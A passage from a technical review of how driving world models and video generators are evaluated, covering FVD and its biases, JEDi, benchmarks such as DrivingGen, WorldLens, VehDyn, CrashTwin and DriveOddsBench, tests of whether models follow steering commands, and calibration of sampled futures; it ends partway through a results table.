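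Another remedy is to run a pedestrian detector on the predicted frame and compare its output with the people in the real one. If the prediction erases the pedestrian, the result drops from one person found out of one to none. A misplaced person counts as found if the position is close enough, and an invented one counts as a false alarm. But the detector makes mistakes, especially on people 10 pixels tall, so evaluators also have to report its score on the real frame. Detectors also do worse on generated images, as the tests of Drive-WM showed.

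### One recording and many possible futures

All four scores treat the recording as the only right answer. If the recording shows a pedestrian waiting at the kerb and the forecast shows them stepping out, the scores penalise the forecast even if both outcomes were equally likely. On average, MSE gives a better score to the half-transparent pedestrian described earlier than to a sharp one who is in the wrong place half the time.

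Researchers who test models with a random input often try to correct for this by drawing many futures and reporting only the best. Villegas and colleagues drew 100 for each test clip and kept the highest PSNR, SSIM and feature similarity. This avoids lowering a model's score for showing alternatives, but it leaves the quality of the other 99 samples unreported.

Suppose the pedestrian did step out, and one model shows this in half of its samples while another shows it in 5%. The chance that at least one of the second model's 100 samples shows it is 99.4%, so the two models would get almost the same best-of-100 score. Yet a planner that draws a single future from the second model would miss the event 19 times out of 20, and it can't pick the best sample because it doesn't have the recording of what happens next. Best-of-100 scoring therefore shows that a model can produce something close to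 the real future, but not how often it does. Reporting the average and worst sample scores as well would reveal some of the difference, but measuring it fully requires scoring the samples as a distribution.

### Comparing collections of images or clips

FID (Fréchet inception distance) and FVD do not match forecasts with recordings one by one. Both start by passing the real and generated material through a trained network. FID uses Inception-v3, an image classifier, on single frames. FVD uses I3D, a network trained to recognise human actions, on short clips. Each image or clip becomes a list of numbers, and a multidimensional bell curve is fitted to the real lists and another to the generated ones. Both scores are the distance between the two curves:

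FD = ‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(Σᵣ^½ Σ_g Σᵣ^½)^½)

The means μ describe the typical image or clip, and the covariances Σ describe the variety around it. Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula reduces to (μᵣ − μ_g)² + (σᵣ − σ_g)², where σ is the standard deviation. The formula therefore penalizes a generator whose clips are right on average but too similar to one another.

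FVD does not penalize a forecast for showing a plausible alternative future. If one forecast shows a pedestrian stepping out and another shows one waiting, FVD can be low as long as the mixture resembles real traffic. But FVD also does not account for which forecast belongs to which recording. Shuffling the forecasts so that each followed the wrong context frames would not change the FVD of the predicted clips.

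A lower distance doesn't always mean better individual samples either. In *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, Lee and Kim (2026) studied an image generator whose FID gets worse with more denoising steps, even though its pictures score higher on a model of human preferences. They split the distance into directions in feature space and found that two thirds of the increase lay along one that roughly separates simple pictures of one subject from cluttered scenes. The extra steps had made the pictures better but less like the cluttered photographs in the reference set.

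### What FVD responds to

Ge, Mahapatra and colleagues (2024), in *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance*, tested how much FVD depends on motion. They made two sets of distorted videos by warping or blurring real ones. In one set, every frame of a clip had the same distortion. In the other, the distortion changed at random from frame to frame, which made the video flicker. Single frames were about equally bad in both sets, with FIDs within about 1% of each other. On six datasets, the flicker raised FVD by only 4% to 36%.

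They then removed all motion by repeating the first frame of each generated video 16 times, and selected 2,048 of the 16,384 frozen clips to make FVD as low as possible. The table shows the results for time-lapse video of the sky. VideoMAE-v2 is a network that learned by filling in hidden parts of unlabelled video, and this version was trained further on clips of hand movements.

| Generator | FVD, moving | FVD, frozen and selected | VideoMAE distance, moving | VideoMAE distance, frozen and selected |
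|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIGAN | 157 | 116 | 175 | 363 |
| TATS | 126 | 126 | 213 | 353 |
| StyleGAN-V | 57 | 104 | 220 | 456 |
| PVDM | 60 | 95 | 143 | 396 |

For two of the four generators, frozen clips score as well as moving ones or better on Fréchet Video Distance (FVD). For the other two, the frozen clips scored worse, though selecting among them still cut their FVD by 32% to 47%. When FVD was computed with VideoMAE features, the frozen clips were clearly worse in all four cases. This matters for driving because the copy-last-frame baseline produces frozen clips.

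I3D's training explains much of this. Its 400 outputs are scores for human actions, such as playing the saxophone, and a network can often recognise the action from a single frame that contains a saxophone. Ge and colleagues compared several networks and attribute most of VideoMAE's advantage to learning without labels. Lee and Kim confirmed the difference by a separate route. In clips with flickering blur, the ten main directions for appearance accounted for 66% of the I3D distance and the ten main directions for flicker for 27%. With VideoMAE the shares were 18% and 61%. (The directions overlap, so the shares need not add up to 100%.)

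None of these experiments used driving video, which is even further from I3D's training data. I3D also takes small square images, typically 224 by 224 pixels, so a pedestrian 40 pixels tall in a frame of 1,024 by 576 shrinks to about 16 pixels.

FVD also requires many clips. Luo and colleagues computed it on increasingly large samples and found that it took 4,350 clips of human actions and 4,700 clips of hand gestures to come within 5% of its value at 5,000 clips. Both numbers are so close to 5,000 that the true requirement may be higher. With 400 features, the covariance has 80,200 distinct entries to estimate, but the KITTI test of Villegas and colleagues had 148 real clips, which supply only 59,200 feature values. Cutting recordings into overlapping clips raises the count but adds little new information, and Luo and colleagues warn that it biases the result.

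They also found that I3D features do not follow a bell curve on any of 11 datasets, including KITTI and BDD100K, so means and covariances leave out part of the difference between real and generated video. Their replacement, JEDi, changes both the features and the distance. The features come from V-JEPA, a network that learned to predict hidden parts of a video in a compressed form. The distance is the maximum mean discrepancy:

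MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are real clips, y and y′ are generated clips, and the function k measures how similar two clips' features are. If the real and generated collections match, a real clip is on average as similar to a generated clip as to another real one, and the result is zero. The calculation doesn't assume that the features follow a bell curve. JEDi's score stabilized after 700 to 800 clips, and its agreement with human ratings was on average 34% better than FVD's.

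JEDi is probably the better choice for small driving test sets, although by this standard 200 clips are too few even for JEDi. *Ctrl-Crash* (2025), which generates videos of car crashes, reports both JEDi and FVD. Most driving papers still use FVD with I3D features, partly because earlier papers did.

### Why FVD figures from different papers rarely match

The driving model Vista has at least five published FVD scores, which differ because of how it was tested. *A Comprehensive Survey on World Models for Embodied AI* (2025) lists 89.4 on nuScenes. The Orbis team measured 414 and later 353 on clips of turns. The benchmark DrivingGen reports 675.7 for one set of clips and 392.8 for another.

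Many choices affect the number:

- Fewer clips generally raise it.
- Longer clips raise it too. Luo and colleagues found this even when they compared two sets of real video from the same dataset.
- Image resizing and file compression change the features.
- Some models receive future maps and boxes, while others have to predict the traffic.
- The real collection may consist of the recordings that match the forecasts or of unrelated clips.

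The survey's nuScenes table lists models that generate images of 128 by 192 pixels in the same column as models that generate 576 by 1,024. In *Ctrl-Crash*, some scores compare 200 generated clips with their matching recordings, one uses 500 random recordings instead, and two are copied from other papers because the code or videos were unavailable. A small gap between scores, such as Vista's 89.4 and DrivingWorld's 90.9 in the survey, therefore means very little. FVD is most useful when one group runs all the models on the same clips with the same code, though the ranking can still depend on which clips the group picks.

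### DrivingGen

*DrivingGen* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 video models under one protocol. Each model generated 100 frames from a single image, plus a text description and a planned path if it could use them. Of the 400 clips, 200 come from internet videos from around the world and have far more snow, fog and darkness than nuScenes. The other 200 come from five driving datasets and include the car's path.

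Besides FVD, the benchmark scores image quality, flicker, the plausibility of the car's movement, and consistency over time. A frozen video would look perfectly consistent, so Zhou and colleagues first measure how fast the picture moves and compare frames further apart when it moves slowly. They also track the road users visible in the first frame and use a vision-language model to classify any disappearance as natural, for example when a road user passes behind another object, or unnatural.

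| Model | FVD, internet clips | FVD, dataset clips | Internet clips with no unnatural disappearance | Overall rank, internet clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Predict2 | 524 | 261 | 87% | 8 |
| Wan2.2 | 609 | 194 | 91% | 4 |
| CogVideoX | 621 | 307 | 77% | 12 |
| Vista | 676 | 393 | 82% | 6 |
| Kling 2.1 | 693 | 321 | 94% | 1 |
| VaViM | 1,447 | 1,222 | 98% | 9 |

CogVideoX has the third-best FVD of all 14 models on the internet clips, but road users vanish unnaturally in 23% of its videos, the highest share of any model. VaViM has the worst FVD but the fewest disappearances. Vista has a better FVD than Kling on one set of clips and a worse FVD on the other. Overall, the commercial general-purpose models have the best images and the most stable road users, while several models built for driving follow the planned path more closely, and no model does well on both visual quality and path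 following.

The disappearance check directly tests whether a pedestrian vanishes, but it starts from the first frame, so it can't detect when someone who should come out from behind a van never appears. It also depends on a language model's judgement of three still images. The overall rank weights every score equally, which is convenient but arbitrary. Zhou and colleagues call this rank a quick summary, not a definitive score.

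People chose between pairs of videos, and how often each model won was compared with its scores. The scores for images and video closely matched these preferences. Those for the car's movement matched less well, probably because software had to estimate the movement from flawed video. The comparison used each model's average, so it doesn't establish that a score can identify the better of two individual clips.

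### WorldLens

*WorldLens* (Liang, Kong and colleagues, 2025) goes further towards testing what generated video is good for, because several of its 24 measures involve running ordinary driving software on the video. The table compares six driving models. Pedestrian realism is the confidence of a classifier, trained on real images, that a cropped figure is a pedestrian. The last row gives the benchmark's upper reference values.

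| Model | FVD | 3D detection | Object tracking | Pedestrian realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiST-4D | 58 | 33.2 | 15.3 | 51% |
| OpenDWM | 90 | 22.0 | 6.9 | 57% |
| DriveDreamer-2 | 127 | 30.9 | 13.3 | 56% |
| X-Scene | 180 | 29.9 | 8.8 | 55% |
| DreamForge | 190 | 26.7 | 10.3 | 77% |
| MagicDrive | 222 | 22.4 | 7.9 | 49% |
| Upper reference | – | 44.7 | 36.3 | 97% |

OpenDWM ranks second on FVD but last on both detection and tracking. DreamForge has the second-worst FVD but by far the most realistic pedestrians. A developer who chose the model with the best FVD would have got the second-least realistic pedestrians. The rank correlation with FVD, which would be 1 if the orders agreed perfectly, is 0.43 for detection and 0.09 for pedestrian realism. Six models are too few for a firm conclusion, and DiST-4D and DriveDreamer-2 had the advantage of some real frames as input.

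Liang and colleagues also tested a planner in simulated worlds generated by five models. It scored 71% to 79% on a combined measure of safety, progress and comfort when its decisions did not affect the simulated car. When they controlled the car, it completed only 7% to 14% of its routes before colliding, leaving the road or running out of time. *Drive&Gen* also uses driving software to judge the realism of generated video, using statistics computed from the software's responses to it.

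Ten annotators rated videos for realism, physical plausibility, consistency and safe behaviour, producing 26,808 records. Average scores were only about 2 to 3 out of 10. OpenDWM scored highest for realism, at 2.76, even though DiST-4D had a better (lower) FVD. The team then trained a vision-language model on the ratings to score new videos automatically. Its scores agreed well with human ratings on clips from a generator outside its training data, so it could make such ratings much cheaper. But a model trained to reproduce human impressions will also miss what people overlook, such as a distant pedestrian who vanishes.

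### Which question can each score answer?

| Score | Question it can answer | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| MSE, PSNR | How close is each pixel to this recording? | Small objects, other plausible futures |
| SSIM | Are edges and textures where they were in this recording? | Small objects, other plausible futures |
| LPIPS | Would a person find the frame similar to the recorded one? | Flicker, other plausible futures |
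| Best of 100 samples | Can the model produce something like the real future? | How often it does |
| FID | Do single frames resemble real ones as a collection? | All motion |
| FVD | Do short clips resemble real ones as a collection, mostly in appearance? | Much of the motion, and whether a forecast fits its own past |
| JEDi, or FVD with VideoMAE features | The same, with more weight on motion | Whether a forecast fits its own past |
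| Detection on predicted frames | Can driving software still find the road users? | Anything the detector misses in real video too |
| Human ratings | Does the video look right? | Details that viewers overlook |

Comparing a forecast with the recording works well a tenth of a second ahead, since few alternatives are possible in that time. Evaluating a forecast of several seconds requires comparing collections of predicted and recorded videos to check realism, and counting the road users that appear, persist and vanish. Neither method shows whether the car in the video moves as a real car would, and *VehDyn* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) found that visual scores correlate only weakly with realistic vehicle motion.

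## Does the predicted scene obey the steering command and the laws of motion?

A planner that compares a left turn with a right turn needs a different forecast for each, and a simulator has to move the car as the driving software commands. Many models follow such commands only roughly. Accuracy on recorded drives is a poor test of whether a model follows commands, because a model can score well while making little use of its action input. The generated car also has to brake and turn no harder than its tyres' grip allows, and other road users have to respond to it.

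### How a model can neglect its action input

Cars change speed and direction gradually. If the last half-second of video shows a steady left turn, the car will almost certainly still be turning left a fifth of a second later. A network trained on recorded drives can therefore infer most of the coming movement from its context frames and gains little by learning what the action input means. Singh and Da Vitoria Lobo compare this with a known fault of networks that learn to drive by imitation, the tendency to continue whatever the car was already doing.

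An ordinary test doesn't expose a model that ignores the supplied action, because that action is nearly the same as the one implied by recent motion. The failure matters when a planner uses the model to evaluate an action the driver didn't take. If the car is heading for a stopped lorry, for example, the model predicts the same crash whether the car brakes or carries on, so braking wrongly appears to make no difference.

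### Replacing the action at test time

Singh and Da Vitoria Lobo trained three forecasters of class maps, one without action input and two with it. One of the two receives the speeds and yaw rates as extra input layers beside the class maps. The other uses them to rescale and shift the network's internal features, a method known as FiLM. After training, they replaced only the future action, keeping the past frames and actions unchanged. The table gives the mean intersection over union for the FiLM version, 0.54 seconds ahead on Cityscapes and 0.6 seconds ahead on BDD100K.

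| Future action supplied | Cityscapes | BDD100K |
|---|---|---|
| True action | 59.5 | 45.6 |
| True speed, but no turning | 51.0 | 45.2 |
| Stop | 42.4 | 40.7 |
| Average action of the training set | 42.4 | 39.1 |
| Action from another drive | 36.3 | 38.6 |
| *Model without action input* | *57.0* | *45.0* |

With the true action, the model scores only 2.5 points higher on Cityscapes than the model without action input, while an action from another drive lowers the score by 23.2 points. The gain is small because it measures only what the action adds to the information in the past frames. The loss measures how much the forecast changes with the action, and its size shows that the model relies on its action input.

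To check the method, Singh and Da Vitoria Lobo built an artificial street in which the future action differed from the past one in 70% of the samples, so the past frames no longer revealed it. Giving the network the action raised its score from 60.0 to 88.0, and giving it a wrong action lowered the score by 31.6 points. They also trained a network on randomly mismatched actions, which it had to learn to ignore. Changing the action altered that network's score by at most 0.02 points. The replacement test can therefore distinguish a model that uses its action from one that does not.

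The two ways of supplying the action gave nearly the same accuracy on real video, but the FiLM version lost 1.6 times as much accuracy when the action was wrong. So two models with similar benchmark scores can respond differently to a planner's commands. The paper concludes that an accuracy gain shows that a model uses the action but not how strongly its predictions depend on it, and that developers should measure this dependence directly.

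A larger loss is not necessarily better. Even a perfect predictor would lose points when a stop command replaced the true action, because it should then predict the view from a stationary car, while the recording comes from a moving one. The recording doesn't show how large that loss should be. In one left turn, at least, the forecast changed in the right direction. With the true action, the pedestrians moved towards the centre of the image, where they appeared in the recording, whereas with each of the four replacements they stayed near the left edge. A planner that relied on one of those four forecasts would place the pedestrians at the side of its view when the car was turning towards them.

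Some replacement actions are also implausible, such as a high speed straight after a standstill, so part of the drop may come from the odd input. But the average action and the action without turning are both ordinary, and they still lowered the score on Cityscapes by 17.1 and 8.5 points. The drops on BDD100K may be smaller partly because the car goes almost straight in 90% of the samples, compared with 81% on Cityscapes. All of these results come from small networks and horizons of at most 0.6 seconds, and Singh and Da Vitoria Lobo do not extend them to larger video models.

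### Reading the car's motion from generated video

A video model outputs only images, so evaluators have to recover the car's path from them. They usually do this with visual odometry, which tracks many points from frame to frame and computes the camera movement that best explains how they shift. They can then compare the recovered positions p̂ₜ with the commanded positions pₜ:

ADE = (1/T) Σₜ ‖p̂ₜ − pₜ‖

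The average displacement error is calculated over all positions on the path, while the final displacement error uses only the last one. ACT-Bench, a 2024 benchmark based on nuScenes, introduced this kind of test for driving models, according to Wang and colleagues, who built the later benchmark VehDyn. ACT-Bench also reports how often the recovered action matches the commanded one.

Video from a single camera does not show the scale of the car's movement. If the street were twice as large and the car drove twice as fast, the video would look the same. Evaluators therefore take the scale from the known height of the camera, estimate it with a depth network, or rescale the recovered path to fit the commanded one.

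Recovering the path from video also adds errors. Wang and colleagues tested three recovery methods on simulator video for which they knew the exact path. The average error was 0.5 m with the method they chose, 0.6 m with the one used for the driving model GEM, and 2.2 m with the one from the benchmark DrivingGen. An engineer who measured a 2 m error with the last method might reject a model that had followed its command perfectly.

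### Steering away from the recorded path

Mittal and colleagues tested Orbis 2 on commands the driver never gave. They took six-second drives through turns and multiplied either the speed or the yaw rate by 0.5 or 1.5. No recording exists of these altered paths, so they recovered the path from each generated video and compared it with the commanded path. The table gives the average displacement error in metres.

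| Command | Orbis | Epona | Orbis 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original path | 2.30 | 1.40 | 1.24 |
| Half speed | 1.39 | 1.76 | 0.22 |
| 1.5 × speed | 3.27 | 2.10 | 1.70 |
| Half yaw rate | 1.31 | 1.81 | 0.59 |
| 1.5 × yaw rate | 3.69 | 2.42 | 2.38 |

Orbis 2 has the lowest error for every command, but the error for altered speed can miss a failure to obey the command, because Mittal and colleagues rescaled each recovered path to fit its target before measuring the error. If the car drives at half speed with an unchanged yaw rate, it points in the same direction at every moment but covers half the distance, so its path is an exact half-size copy of the original. A model that ignored the speed command and repeated the recorded drive would therefore have zero error after rescaling. In closed-loop testing, such a model would carry the car past a stop line even though the driving software had braked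 in time, and an engineer would wrongly blame the software.

Rescaling the path cannot hide a wrong yaw rate, because a wrong yaw rate changes the path's shape. In a six-second turn at 5 m/s and 0.2 radians a second, for example, a model that ignored a halved yaw rate and repeated the original turn would be off by about 3 m on average. Orbis 2's error of 0.59 m is far smaller. Ignoring a yaw rate 1.5 times as high would also give an error of about 3 m, so Orbis 2's 2.38 m for sharper turns is much weaker evidence that it follows the command, though the turns in the test may be faster or tighter than this example. Epona does almost as well on the sharper turns. If the generated car turns less sharply than commanded, it drifts wide in the bend, and a planner would then reject a safe path because the forecast shows the car in the oncoming lane.

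### VehDyn: does the car move like a real one?

A video can follow the commanded path and still show a car that stops too quickly or corners too hard. To test for this, Wang and colleagues connected two simulators. CARLA draws the scene, and CarSim computes how the car's tyres, suspension and weight respond. They combined five vehicles, four levels of road grip, three manoeuvres (emergency braking and a lane change to either side), four speeds from 20 to 108 km/h, 14 streets and three heights of the sun, for a total of 10,080 configurations. Many pairs of clips differ in only one factor, so the benchmark can test, for example, whether the same car takes longer to stop on wet stone than on dry asphalt.

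They fine-tuned 11 video models on these clips and tested a twelfth as released. The scores have three levels:

- **Trajectory** covers the distance from the true path.
- **Kinematics** covers errors in forward and sideways speed, and in how far the car pitches, rolls and turns.
- **Dynamics** covers whether the acceleration is physically possible, and whether responses such as braking distance change correctly with the vehicle, grip and speed.

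Each level is scored from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The first row gives the scores of the simulator's own video, measured with the same software. The last column ranks the models by conventional measures of visual quality, including FVD.

| Video | Trajectory | Kinematics | Dynamics | Total | Visual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator's own | 0.984 | 0.847 | 0.784 | 2.616 | – |
| DrivingWorld | 0.931 | 0.853 | 0.718 | 2.502 | 9 |
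| Cosmos 3 Nano | 0.917 | 0.835 | 0.650 | 2.402 | 4 |
| LTX-Video 2.5 | 0.945 | 0.845 | 0.599 | 2.389 | 1 |
| GEM | 0.884 | 0.821 | 0.633 | 2.338 | 11 |
| Vista | 0.848 | 0.809 | 0.603 | 2.260 | 12 |
| Epona | 0.802 | 0.780 | 0.610 | 2.192 | 10 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 0.713 | 0.676 | 0.484 | 1.873 | 6 |

Wang and colleagues count ten of the twelve models as having trajectory scores within 20% of the score for the simulator's own video (their published scores suggest eleven), and they call this level nearly saturated. The scores are this high partly because a model scores zero only when its average error reaches 24 m. Vista's average error of 4.2 m still scores 0.83, although the lanes in these scenes are only 3.5 m wide. A high score therefore doesn't show that the car stayed in its lane.

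The gap is wider on dynamics, where the best model, DrivingWorld, reaches 91.6% of the simulator's score. Cosmos 3 Nano reaches 83%, GEM 81%, and the rest 78% or less.

One of the dynamics measures is the friction-circle test. Tyres have a limited amount of grip, which braking and cornering share:

√(aₓ² + a_y²) ≤ μg

Here aₓ is the car's lengthwise acceleration, a_y is its sideways acceleration, μ is the friction coefficient of the road, and g is 9.81 m/s². The benchmark allows an extra 0.5 m/s² for measurement noise and simplifications. On wet stone, with μ = 0.5, the threshold is 5.4 m/s². A car that brakes at 4.5 m/s² while swerving at 3.5 m/s² has a combined acceleration of 5.7 m/s² and fails, although it could do either on its own. On dry asphalt, with μ = 0.85, the threshold is 8.8 m/s² and the same manoeuvre passes.

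The simulator's video passes in 90% of frames on average, the best model (CogVideoX 1.5) in 74%, and Epona in 39%. Such a failure could lead a planner to brake too late. At 72 km/h on wet stone, a car needs at least 41 m to stop. If the generated car brakes at 8 m/s², which is impossible on that surface, it stops in 25 m, and the planner wrongly calculates that the real car can stop for a pedestrian 30 m ahead. The real car would still be doing 37 km/h when it reached the pedestrian.

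A generated car that hardly brakes or turns also passes the friction test, so the benchmark needs the other dynamics measures too. CogVideoX stays within the grip limit most often, but when the vehicle, grip or speed changes, its response changes in the right direction in only 58% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. Epona ranks the conditions well, responding more strongly where the real car does, but its accelerations often exceed the grip limit. Because the motion recovered from video is noisy, even the simulator's own video gets the direction right in only 72% of comparisons, just 22 percentage points above guessing.

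DrivingWorld may have learned less about friction than its lead in dynamics suggests. The four driving models received the car's true path or position at each step, which already contains the correct braking distance, while the other models received only a first frame and a caption. But a model given the true path does not always follow it. Vista had the path and was off by 4.2 m on average, compared with 1.7 m for LTX-Video, which did not have it.

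The measurements of the car's tilt and heading are also weak. Ten of the twelve models have a lower pitch error than the simulator's own video. That video is correct by definition, so the errors must come largely from the recovery software. The camera sits 8.5 m behind the car, which helps people judge how the body tilts. A car's own cameras don't provide this view, and models trained on front-camera video had to adapt to it during fine-tuning, which could partly explain a low score. The roads are straight and the tests include no interaction with traffic, so VehDyn is better evidence about braking and lane changes than about driving through a town.

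Visual quality was a poor guide to how realistically vehicles moved. The rank correlation between the visual and VehDyn rankings is 0.39, and this estimate is uncertain because it covers only twelve models. An engineer who chose a model for testing driving software by its visual quality might pick SkyReels-V2, which ranks second on that measure but seventh for vehicle motion, and would learn little about whether the software brakes in time. Fifty licensed drivers compared the generated clips with the simulator's versions, and their judgments agreed much better with the VehDyn score, with a correlation of 0.86.

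### Do other road users respond?

*BirdDreams* (Seo, Seo and colleagues, 2026) predicts the other cars' paths, because replayed traffic cannot react to a new manoeuvre. The system, from Nvidia and the Korean university KAIST, generates front-camera video and a simple map-like video from above. In the overhead view, a metre has the same length everywhere and cars rarely hide one another, so the movement of traffic should be easier to learn. To apply a steering command, the system shifts and rotates its latest overhead frame as if only the ego vehicle had moved. The network uses the result as a guide and predicts how the other traffic moves.

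When BirdDreams received the recorded path as its command, the average displacement error was 3.8 m on a set of Nvidia's driving clips and 3.4 m on nuScenes. A version of OmniDreams, a related model that generates only the camera view, had errors of 5.9 and 5.4 m, and Vista had 9.7 and 6.7 m. BirdDreams is clearly better, but it is still off by about a lane's width. (These figures include any error in recovering the path.)

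Seo and colleagues then gave the ego vehicle paths that differed from the recording. In their examples, a crossing car stops when the ego vehicle drives on, and a following car slows down after the ego vehicle cuts in. Twenty-five people also compared paired videos from BirdDreams and OmniDreams, making 375 choices in total. Both models received the road layout but no information about where other cars would go. The raters found the traffic more realistic in BirdDreams in 57% of the choices and in OmniDreams in 24%, and the rest were ties.

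The raters also marked what was wrong with the video they liked less. They marked impossible movements, such as cars that vanish or pass through objects, in 27% of all comparisons for OmniDreams and 9% for BirdDreams. They marked missing reactions to the ego vehicle in 19% and 11%, respectively. But BirdDreams lost far fewer comparisons, so its videos had fewer chances to be marked. Raters cited a missing reaction in nearly half of BirdDreams's losses and a third of OmniDreams's. The overhead view seems to have improved how traffic moves more than how it reacts to the ego vehicle.

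These ratings measure whether the traffic looks plausible, since nobody knows what the other drivers would have done. BirdDreams can produce a collision or no collision from the same start and ego path, depending on the random numbers used. A tester who ran such a scene once could wrongly conclude that the manoeuvre was safe.

How much a missing reaction matters depends on how far ahead the model predicts. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* points out that drivers take about a second to notice and respond, so other cars can reasonably continue as they were for the first second. After that, the test result can be wrong in either direction. If a following car never brakes when the ego vehicle moves into its lane, the engineer sees a rear-end collision and rejects a lane change that a real driver would have made room for. If crossing cars always stop, the engineer may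 conclude that the software doesn't need to give way.

Some simulators let the tester choose how other drivers react. In *CausalDrive* (2026), a text prompt can make them yield or rush ahead while the starting scene and the ego vehicle's path stay the same, so the tester can try both cases. Passing a test in which other drivers yield shows only that the software copes when they do, not how often they will.

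### Are collisions rendered credibly?

If a collision is unavoidable, the simulator should show one. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Physics-Grounded Benchmark for Multi-Agent Dynamics in World Models*, tested eight video models on crashes between two vehicles. Their benchmark, CrashTwin, has 344 test scenes, 300 of them simulated and 44 real, though three commercial models ran on a smaller set. Software reconstructs the vehicles' paths in three dimensions from each generated video, then compares their motion a quarter of a second before and after contact. Over such a short time, the forces between the vehicles dominate, so their total momentum should hardly change. The momentum error is

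J = ‖Σ mᵢvᵢ⁺ − Σ mᵢvᵢ⁻‖ / Σ mᵢ‖vᵢ⁻‖

where mᵢ is the mass of vehicle i, and vᵢ⁻ and vᵢ⁺ are its velocities before and after the impact. Suppose a car at 10 m/s hits a stationary car of the same mass. If they lock together and move on at 5 m/s, J is 0. If the video shows the struck car moving off at 5 m/s while the first car continues at 10 m/s, J is 0.5. The total kinetic energy has also risen by 25%, although a real crash uses up energy by deforming the cars. The benchmark has separate checks for energy and rotation.

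The best model, the larger version of Cosmos-Predict2, had an average momentum error of 0.68, compared with 0.77 for Google's Veo 3.1 and 0.96 for the small model SkyReel-1.3B. The original crash footage scored 0.31, so much of the error comes from the measurement. On simulated crashes, the reconstruction gave an energy gain of 0.21, while the simulator's own data showed zero. Its speed estimates were off by about 4 m/s per vehicle on average, in crashes where the cars approached at 7 to 14 m/s. The average scores can still separate good models from bad ones, but the result for a single clip is unreliable.

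The scores also combine two kinds of failure, missing a collision and getting its physics wrong. If the vehicles never touch, the clip automatically gets an error of 1.0 for momentum, rotation and energy. SkyReel's three scores all lie between 0.94 and 0.97, which suggests that most of its clips contain no collision, even though the model received a description of one. A planner has to reject any path that leads to a collision, so whether contact occurs matters most. Missing a collision is therefore the more dangerous failure, because it makes a dangerous path look safe.

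The movement after impact matters more to an engineer who wants to know how severe a crash would be. In one example from Chen and colleagues, a generated truck loses its sideways motion on impact and lines up with the car it hit, so an engineer would miss the possibility that the truck slides into the next lane and hits someone else. In a Veo 3.1 clip, two vehicles nearly stop when they collide and then speed up again, which would make the crash seem more violent than it was. In another clip, a van passes through the other vehicle, and software that checked only whether the van kept moving would record a near miss.

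Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned the smaller Cosmos-Predict2 on crash videos, which cut its momentum error from 0.89 to 0.65. Some of this improvement may have come from more of its clips containing a collision. Reporting the share of clips without contact separately would show how much came from better physics.

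## Do predicted events occur as often as real ones?

Engineers can estimate a planner's risk by counting its failures in generated video, but the estimate depends on how often the model generates dangerous events. Suppose the car ahead brakes hard in 2% of real continuations, and the planner fails in a tenth of those cases. The planner then fails in 0.2% of real continuations. If the car ahead brakes hard in only 0.5% of generated continuations, the estimated failure rate is 0.05%, a quarter of the true rate. This error can occur even if every video looks realistic and obeys the laws of motion.

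A model is calibrated if events occur as often in its sampled futures as they do in reality. Three benchmarks from 2026 test whether video models are calibrated, one using recorded driving and two using simple scenes such as dice rolls. No model was calibrated throughout any of the benchmarks.

### Ranking the real outcome

A recording contains only one future for each history. If the car ahead brakes in 5 of a model's 16 samples and the real car did not brake, the model may have had the odds exactly right or badly wrong. Weather forecasters have the same problem. As Dirkson and Buehner (2025) explain in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, a single outcome cannot reveal the distribution it came from, so forecasters check their probabilities over many forecasts together. A common method is to rank the real outcome among the samples:

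1. Draw K sampled futures from one history and measure the same quantity in each, such as the gap to the car ahead after four seconds.
2. Measure that quantity in the recording.
3. Count how many samples lie below the real value. This count is the rank, from 0 to K.
4. Repeat for many histories and plot how often each rank occurs.

If the model is correct, every rank is equally likely. The real value and the K samples are then K + 1 independent draws from the same distribution, so each of them has the same chance of being the lowest, the second lowest and so on. Exactly one of them takes each position, so these K + 1 equal chances add up to 1:

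P(rank = r) = 1/(K + 1), for r = 0, 1, …, K

The result is the same for an empty motorway and a busy crossing, so an evaluator can pool ranks from different histories without knowing the true odds for any of them. With 16 samples, the real value has a 1/17 chance of lying below all of them and the same chance of lying above all of them, so it should fall outside their range in 2/17, or 11.8%, of cases.

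Values sometimes tie, for example when tracking software loses a car and repeats its last reading. The evaluator then picks a rank at random from the tied positions. In a simulation by Liu and colleagues with only two possible outcomes, the test wrongly rejected a perfect model about 5% of the time with random tie-breaking, and every time without it. *IRENE* (2026), a recurrent network that forecasts rain over Italy from radar, also breaks ties at random.

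The shape of the plot suggests what is wrong. According to *GenCast* (2023), which describes an AI weather model, samples too close together tend to produce a U shape, and samples too spread out tend to produce a hump in the middle. A slope suggests that the samples are generally too high or too low.

### DriveOddsBench

Liu and colleagues applied this test to driving video in DriveOddsBench, published in November 2026. They took 200 moments from 200 different Argoverse 2 recordings. Each model received the previous two seconds of front-camera video, or as much of it as the model accepts, and generated the next six seconds 16 times. With eleven models, this made 35,200 videos. Software then measured up to five quantities, depending on the traffic situation:

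- the gap to a moving car ahead, after four seconds
- the gap to a braking or stopped car ahead, after four seconds
- the sideways distance to a car in the next lane, after two seconds
- the position of an oncoming car, after one second
- the distance the ego vehicle travels in four seconds at a junction

The team fixed its hypotheses, measurement software and main analysis before measuring any test clip, so it could not choose the analysis to suit the results.

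| Model | Type | Real outcome outside all 16 samples | Spread ratio | Gain over ignoring the scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Correct model* | – | *11.8%* | *1* | *Unknown* |
| Orbis 2 | Driving | 28.0% | 0.76 | 56% |
| Cosmos3-Nano | General | 29.5% | 0.70 | 45% |
| ReWorld-Video | Driving | 30.2% | 0.79 | 37% |
| Wan2.1-VACE | General | 40.6% | 0.66 | 34% |
| DrivingWorld | Driving | 42.4% | 0.63 | 18% |
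| Cosmos3-Edge | General | 43.8% | 0.67 | 6% |
| Epona | Driving | 49.5% | 0.57 | 26% |
| LTX-2.5 | General | 50.2% | 0.50 | 30% |
| Vista | Driving | 51.2% | 0.49 | −17% |
| VaViM | Driving | 54.5% | 0.36 | −30% |
| DriveLaW-Video | Driving | 61.2% | 0.42 | 12% |

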